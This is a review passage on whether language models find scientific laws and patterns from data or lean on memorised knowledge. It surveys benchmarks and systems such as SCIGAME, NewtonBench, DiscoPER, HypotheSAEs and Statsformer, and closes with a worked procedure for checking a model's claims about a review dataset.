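Zhao and colleagues report that models given four fixed observations and no list of candidate formulas had an average strict success rate of 58.6% on historical laws. When they altered the laws, the rate fell to zero for all nine models. On the relations from recent papers, it fell from 21.3% to 8.9%. Averaging the nine models' published results gives somewhat lower figures (52.4%, 17.0% and 8.6%) but the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar priors hinder the models once a law has changed.

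The full results for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested, suggest a different explanation. Each cell gives weak success first, then strict success.

| Law | No observations | Four fixed observations | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, real | 56.7% / 36.7% | 100% / 66.7% | 100% / 63.3% |
| Historical, altered | 0% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 95.0% / 1.7% |
| Recent, real | 23.6% / 0% | 90.3% / 20.8% | 100% / 19.4% |
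| Recent, altered | 0% / 0% | 41.7% / 9.7% | 98.6% / 16.7% |

When it could run its own experiments, the model predicted the altered historical laws accurately in 95% of runs. These predictions can't have come from the familiar laws, because Zhao and colleagues checked that the original formulas fail the prediction test in the altered worlds. But the model almost never wrote down the exact formula. Zhao and colleagues note that strong models tend to fit the data with polynomials, which can predict well without having the right form.

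Prior knowledge does affect strict success, but mostly by helping with the real laws. Without any observations, the model wrote the exact formula for 36.7% of the real historical laws but for none of the recent relations. When the model chose its own experiments, its strict success on the recent relations was nearly the same for real and altered versions (19.4% and 16.7%). The large gap on historical laws may therefore mainly be because an exact formula is easier to remember than to work out.

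### Whether four observations are enough

Another possible cause of the zero under the fixed protocol is that four observations may not be enough to determine an altered law. Suppose a pendulum's period is a constant multiplied by powers of its length, mass and starting angle. That formula has four unknowns, the constant and three exponents. Four well-chosen measurements can determine them only if the model already knows the formula's form, and no measurements are left to check it. Any extra term makes four measurements too few. Zhao and colleagues list up to three changes to each historical law, and for the pendulum these include a term that combines length and mass.

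Four observations are enough for a model to identify a real law, because it can supply the rest from memory. When the law has been altered, the same memory gives the wrong answer. The instructions warned that the world "may differ from familiar laws", which gave a model reason to be careful but no information about what the new law was.

If this explanation is right, more data should help, and it did. On altered relations from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's weak success rate rose from 41.7% with four fixed observations to 65.3% with eight. When it chose its own experiments, most successful runs on these tasks took between 9 and 64 steps. Zhao and colleagues also gave the model a formula that combined the real and altered versions, leaving it to work out which one applied. With this formula and four observations, GPT-6 Astra predicted the altered historical laws correctly every time. As in the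 number game, the model weighed the evidence properly once it had the right candidate.

Zhao and colleagues argue instead that the models were limited by the relations they inferred, not by the evidence they collected, because failed runs made more observations than successful ones. But harder problems naturally take more observations, and the comparison includes tasks with a supplied formula, where one measurement was often enough. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a better way to separate the two explanations, a test that keeps the law fixed and switches between observations that provably can't determine it and observations that can.

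Letting models choose their own experiments helped only the stronger ones. On the altered recent relations, GPT-5.6 Terra's weak success fell from 30.6% with fixed observations to 5.6% when it designed its own experiments. GPT-6 Astra still gave its written explanations of those relations an average score of 0.815 out of 1, so a convincing explanation did not reliably indicate that the formula worked.

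### Other tests with unfamiliar laws

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well 14 models remember published laws by asking them to write down 118 formulas from a description of the variables alone. There were 11 formulas that every model could reproduce and 46 that none could. The models then had to query a simulator to discover a new version of each law, usually the published formula with something added.

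For the laws that every model remembered, 92% of attempts recovered at least the published part of the formula, compared with 61% for those that no model remembered. In both groups, 12 to 13% of attempts recovered the complete new law. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, all 14 models found the published part but none found the rest.

Memory therefore helped the models find the published part of the law but didn't lead to more complete discoveries. Among attempts that found the published part, about one in seven found the whole law when the formula was familiar, and about one in five when it wasn't. This fits with models tending to stop once they recognise a known formula, but the evidence is weak because only 11 formulas were familiar to every model, and it may have taken a stronger model to find the published part of an unfamiliar law. The differences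 between models were much larger, with GPT-6 recovering 42% of the complete laws and GPT-4o mini none.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) introduced many of the methods that later benchmarks use. Its 324 tasks alter known laws in 12 areas of physics, for example by making gravity weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. A published summary reports that GPT-5, the best model tested, recovered 75.9% of the laws on average and 40.3% in the most complex systems. That is far above the strict rates in *SCIGAME*, which suggests that the size and kind of the alteration matter at least as much as the fact that a law is unfamiliar. Zheng and colleagues also found that giving the stronger models a tool for running code could make them do worse, because they settled on an early formula instead of exploring further.

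The way a model collects its measurements also affects its score. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, gave GPT-4.1 mini a program that chose the measurements and calculated simple diagnostics, then had the model write the law in a fresh prompt. On medium-difficulty *NewtonBench* tasks with code available, the share of laws recovered rose from 16.7% to 40.3%, with fewer than half as many measurements. For the larger GPT-4.1, the share rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%, though average prediction error fell by about three-quarters. The models had the same prior knowledge with and without the program, so a low score on an altered law can also reflect a poor search.

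An earlier benchmark, *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), rearranged 100 textbook physics equations into 111 less familiar forms and created 128 more problems by adding invented terms to known equations. In tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the best methods solved 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of those with invented terms. Without the data, GPT-4o mini solved 7.2% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the others. Even these older models must therefore have used the data to find most of their correct formulas.

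## Checks and system designs that make the data decide

Most remedies described so far try to change the model's answer, through symbol tuning, clearer instructions, an option to say that the data are insufficient, or a memo about what a chart looks like. Each helped under some conditions and did little under others. Another approach is to let the model suggest patterns and use a program to check them against the data and select which to report. The report can then be grounded in the data even if every suggestion came from prior knowledge, because the program would have rejected any pattern the data didn't support.

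### A model proposes and a test decides

Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, built a system of this kind called DiscoPER. (This is a third Zhao, unconnected with the peptide experiment or *SCIGAME*.) It works in rounds, with three steps:

- **Propose:** a language model reads a summary of the table, some sample rows and any images. It writes one hypothesis and chooses a statistical test for it, such as a correlation or a comparison of two groups.
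- **Evaluate:** a program runs the test on the training part of the data. The model may adjust the test at this stage, but the program then runs it only once on a held-out part.
- **Reflect:** every five rounds, a separate agent reads the accepted and rejected hypotheses and suggests gaps to explore or hidden common causes to check.

To be accepted, a hypothesis needs an effect size of at least 0.2 and a p-value of at most 0.05 on both the training and held-out data. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The held-out effect must also be at least 60% of the training effect, so a correlation of 0.5 in the training data must be at least 0.3 in the held-out data.

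Zhao and colleagues tested whether these rules stop prior knowledge from being presented as discovery. They altered a table of 800 wildlife observations so that five well-known ecological patterns no longer held, but left the photographs unchanged.

| Known pattern | Pattern in the altered table |
|---|---|
| Birds move north in spring | Birds' latitude doesn't vary with the season |
| Fungi appear mostly in autumn | 77% of fungus records fall in spring |
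| Species are more varied near the equator | Species are less varied near the equator |
| Large mammals have wide ranges | Mammals have narrow ranges and insects wide ones |
| Plants peak in spring and summer | Plants peak in winter |

Over 50 rounds, the model kept proposing hypotheses from its own knowledge, such as fungi peaking in autumn, and drew only a minority from the data. Most of the hypotheses failed the held-out test, and those that passed matched the patterns in the altered table.

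The count of prior-based proposals is rough. Zhao and colleagues classed a proposal as data-based if the model had used a tool to examine the dataset while writing it. But the model had also seen a summary of the table before each proposal, so some proposals counted as prior-based may have drawn on the data too. The finding about accepted hypotheses doesn't depend on this classification.

On the unaltered table, 72.7% of DiscoPER's hypotheses passed, and it recovered eight of nine patterns taken from published ecology. Much of that 72.7% probably came from the model already knowing the answers, since most proposals failed once the table contradicted ecology. On artificial images of coloured shapes, where prior knowledge could not help, DiscoPER recovered three of eight planted patterns. It found both patterns that needed only the table, but just one of the six that required looking at the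 images. Zhao and colleagues attribute the misses to errors in classifying the images, which made the tests too noisy to confirm hypotheses that were often correct.

### Testing claims about text

Text needs an extra step, because a program can't count how many reviews mention a theme until a person or a model has judged each review. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, divided the work between two models. The first read samples from two groups of texts and proposed 60 hypotheses. The second judged whether each hypothesis $h$ was true of each text $x$, which gave the hypothesis a score:

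$$V(h) = \text{average of } T(h,x) \text{ in group A} - \text{average of } T(h,x) \text{ in group B}$$

$T(h,x)$ is 1 if hypothesis $h$ is certainly true of text $x$ and 0 if it is certainly false. A hypothesis true of 30% of one group and 10% of the other scores 0.2, the difference between the two proportions.

They tested the system on 300 artificial problems. In each, the groups differed in one way that was relevant to the user's question and in a more obvious way that was not, such as language. Reporting the highest-scoring hypothesis instead of a random one raised the share of GPT-4's hypotheses that matched the relevant difference from 8% to 27%. Withholding the user's question lowered these figures to 5% and 15%.

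An earlier system by the same group showed a larger improvement. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), a GPT-3 model gave a description similar to a human one for 7% of tasks by itself and 61% after further training and re-ranking. The comparison combines these two changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

On real texts, the 2023 system produced 3,296 supposed differences. Zhong and colleagues picked 21 that were relevant and looked likely to hold, and paid people to judge held-out texts. Only 13 held up after a correction designed to keep false discoveries below 10%. A judging model is therefore useful for filtering candidate differences, but its results still need checking. Human judges can be influenced by their expectations too. One of the 13 findings was that women's accounts of happy moments mention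 family more often than men's, and Zhong and colleagues warn that judges who associate women with family may read it into a text. Hiding the group label from judges helps, unless they can infer the group from the text.

### Finding features before naming them

The systems above still prompt a model to suggest what might distinguish two groups, which invites a familiar answer. HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, instead selects the distinguishing features statistically before a language model names them. It first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then re-expresses each embedding using a few features out of roughly a thousand, without using the outcome the researcher cares about. Many of these features match a recognisable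 idea. A regression then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model names each selected feature by comparing texts in which it is strong with texts in which it is weak.

Movva and colleagues compared this method with three others on real data. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset, and the table shows how many still predicted the outcome in held-out texts.

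| Method | Source of the hypotheses | News headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Features extracted first, named afterwards | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| NLParam | Parts of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| HypoGeniC | A model prompted with labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 |

HypotheSAEs also matched planted topics much better than HypoGeniC did, with F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.67 against 0.12 to 0.25. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4o used to name the features for HypotheSAEs. The count also penalises overlapping hypotheses. As a set, HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but some merely restated the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the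 overall dining experience".

Prior knowledge can still enter when the model names a feature. Movva and colleagues prove that if a name predicts a smaller difference in outcome than its feature does, the gap is no larger than a quantity that measures how badly the name fits. They therefore had a model check each candidate name on 200 texts and kept the one that fitted best.

A feature may predict an outcome for an uninteresting reason. For example, talk of national parks predicts an American politician's party partly because some states have more public land than others. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) adapted HypotheSAEs to look for differences within subgroups that the researcher chooses. To test this, they planted differences in summaries of bills and made the relevant topics progressively rarer.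 The F1 scores at the hardest setting are below.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Prompting a model with sample texts | 0.08–0.09 |
| A model describing 20 texts split at random | 0.23 |
| Ordinary feature selection | 0.23 |
| Feature selection within topics, with rare topics given more weight | 0.53 |
| A model shown examples of the true difference | 0.68 |

The random split is a valuable control because its two halves had no systematic difference. Its score of 0.23 therefore came from generic guesses about topics, and ordinary feature selection did no better. The method that scored 0.53 had information about which topics mattered, but not about how the groups differed within them.

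In an ordinary table, the columns are already features, so a program can test many relationships without a language model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compares relationships proposed by a language model with those found by a regression scan. In test data, only 11% of the model's relationships held, compared with 28% of the scan's and 6% of random pairs. Checking the candidates on training data first raised the rates to 33% for the model and 30% for the scan, so the check accounted for most of the model's success. After duplicates were merged, 19 of the model's relationships had held, and the scan had also found 16 of them.

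### What a test can't repair

As in the number game, no test can accept a pattern that nobody proposes. If each proposal has a 2% chance of naming a particular pattern, 60 independent proposals will miss it about 30% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will miss it about 94% of the time.

A model may propose only a narrow range of hypotheses. When DiscoPER ran without its reflection step, 92% of its hypotheses were that one thing was higher or greater than another, and none involved an interaction between variables. Reflection lowered that share to 69%, and one of its suggestions led to an accepted finding, about where fungi and plants live, that the version without reflection never proposed. A system can miss patterns even when most of its hypotheses pass. With Claude Opus 4.6, 76.5% of DiscoPER's hypotheses passed, slightly more than with the default Claude Sonnet model, but the system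 recovered four of the nine published patterns instead of eight.

Held-out data also can't expose a flawed method, because the flaw affects both the original and the held-out data. In Yang's medical task, adjusting for visits after the exposure made a harmless exposure look harmful. An agent making this mistake would probably see the same false effect in the held-out patients. Testing on new rows guards against chance findings and analyses fitted too closely to the original data, but someone still has to check that the test answers the question.

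### Using the prior openly

A system can also ask for the model's prior, write it down and let the data determine how much it counts. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, do this in a prediction system called Statsformer. A language model gives each column $j$ a relevance score $v_j$, based on what the column means. The system then fits several kinds of statistical model, some of which use the scores. In a regression that penalises every column it uses, for example, the penalty is roughly

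$$w_j = v_j^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose one column scores 0.8 and another 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, using the second column costs 8 times as much as using the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it costs 64 times as much. With $\alpha = 0$, both cost the same and the prior has no effect.

Statsformer divides the rows into several parts, and each of these versions predicts the rows in one part after training on the others. Statsformer then gives more weight to the versions that together predict best, so the prior gains influence only if it improves predictions for rows that the fitted model hasn't seen. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues prove that, apart from statistical error, the result is at least as accurate as the best weighted combination of the versions, including those that ignore the prior.

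With scores from OpenAI's o3, the prior reduced the average error by 0 to 4.6% on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, a leukaemia dataset with 1,000 gene columns and only 189 patients, it cut the error by 26%. When the researchers inverted the scores to favour irrelevant columns, performance returned to about the level without a prior. In simulations, even a perfect prior made almost no difference with 500 rows and 30 columns.

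These safeguards protect predictions but not explanations. If two columns predict equally well, the prior can still determine which one the system relies on. And if the language model was trained on published results from the same dataset, its scores will improve predictions for rows that aren't really new to it.

Another option is to ask a model for a full prior distribution, which gives both the size of an effect and how uncertain it is. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) did this for heart disease and the strength of concrete in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*. Each model suggested a narrower and a wider set of priors. The table shows the average distance between each set and the estimates from the data alone, where 0 is a perfect match.

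| Model | Heart disease, narrower | Heart disease, wider | Concrete, narrower | Concrete, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

The models' priors had the direction of the effects right but often expressed too much or too little certainty. For heart disease, all three models favored their narrower priors, although the wider ones were closer to the data for Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT's narrower priors for concrete were badly overconfident, while its wider priors for heart disease were so vague that they contributed almost nothing. Using the priors didn't significantly improve predictions for either dataset, which Riegler and colleagues attribute to the amount of data. They also note that a disagreement between a prior and the data doesn't prove the prior wrong. In the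 heart dataset, for example, 46% of patients had the disease, far more than in the general population.

In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) measure a model's certainty from its next-word probabilities instead of asking the model to state it. They give the model sentences such as "The impact of age on heart disease is" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. They use the average over many phrasings to set the size of the prior, and the variation between phrasings to set its width. On 15 datasets with deliberately unrepresentative training rows, these priors recovered 42% of the lost performance on average. But a model can give the same wrong answer to every phrasing, so consistency isn't a reliable sign of accuracy.

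A recorded prior can also guide the search for patterns. AutoDiscovery asks a model how likely a hypothesis is before and after a test, then looks for more hypotheses that change the model's belief. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that if the starting beliefs never change, the system keeps counting results as surprising even when they follow from its earlier discoveries.

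### A procedure for one's own dataset

Someone with a single file and an ordinary assistant can combine six checks.

| Check | Sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask without the data | The same claims appear | Claims that the model invents only when it has a file |
| Duplicate one group under the other's name | The model reports a difference | Stereotyping of texts that aren't exact copies |
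| Shuffle the group labels | The same claims return in the same direction | Real patterns that the model overlooks |
| Replace the group names with "A" and "B" | A claim disappears | Differences invented without any help from names |
| Plant a pattern | The model doesn't report it | Failure to find patterns subtler than the planted one |
| Count on held-out rows | The difference disappears | Patterns nobody proposed, and misleading comparisons |

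Suppose a hotel chain has 1,000 reviews from business travellers and 1,000 from holidaymakers, and an analyst wants to know how they differ. (The numbers are invented.) The analyst sets aside a random half of each group and gives the model the other half. Because the model's answers vary, the analyst runs each version ten times and counts how often each claim appears.

| Claim | No data | Original file | Shuffled labels | Neutral names |
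|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business travellers complain more about Wi-Fi | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Holidaymakers praise breakfast more | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Holidaymakers complain more about check-in queues | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The claim about queues probably comes from the reviews, since it never appears without them and nearly vanishes when the labels are random. The claim about breakfast seems to come from the group names. The Wi-Fi claim is harder to judge. The model makes it whatever the file contains, so its original answer isn't evidence for the claim. But the model often still makes it when the groups have neutral names, which suggests that the reviews support it. Reviews can reveal their group, for instance by mentioning a conference, so neutral names may not fully hide which group is which.

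The analyst should draw a new shuffle for every run. If a tenth of reviews contain a particular complaint, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 3.7 percentage points between two groups of 500 in about one shuffle in 20. A model that reads the file carefully may report such a gap, but its direction will vary from one shuffle to the next, whereas a claim that comes from the group names will keep the same direction.

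For the duplicated group, the analyst copies the 500 business reviews and labels the copies "holidaymakers". In six of ten runs, the model describes differences that don't exist. In the other four, it writes code and finds the copies.

To test whether the model misses patterns, the analyst adds a complaint about slow lifts, worded in various ways, to 75 holiday reviews and 15 business reviews that don't mention lifts. The model reports the resulting difference, 15% of holiday reviews against 3% of business reviews, in only four of ten runs. At that rate, a single run would probably miss a similar real difference, while three runs would have about a 78% chance of finding it at least once. The analyst should therefore collect claims from several runs before testing any of them.

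The last step uses the reviews the analyst set aside. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question about one review, such as "Does this guest complain about the Wi-Fi?" A model answers it for all 1,000 reviews without seeing the group labels, a person checks a sample of the answers, and a program does the counting. This check works best in a new session. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), the verifying agent has no access to the discovery session and is instructed to try to disprove the claim.

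With shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in groups of $n$ reviews each, and an overall share $p$, the program calculates

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}}$$

For queues, this is $0.06/0.0198$, or about 3.0.

| Held-out reviews | Business | Holiday | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about Wi-Fi | 90 of 500 (18%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | 0.00003 |
| Praises breakfast | 150 of 500 (30%) | 155 of 500 (31%) | 0.73 |
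| Complains about check-in queues | 40 of 500 (8%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 0.002 |

With three claims, a cautious threshold is 0.05 divided by 3, or about 0.017. The claims about Wi-Fi and queues pass, and the one about breakfast fails. The analyst can report the Wi-Fi difference even though the model would have claimed it without reading any reviews, because the count is now the evidence for it.

The count still doesn't explain the difference. If most holidaymakers stayed at the chain's two largest hotels, the queues may be due more to those hotels than to the guests. To find out, the analyst would have to compare the two groups within each hotel.
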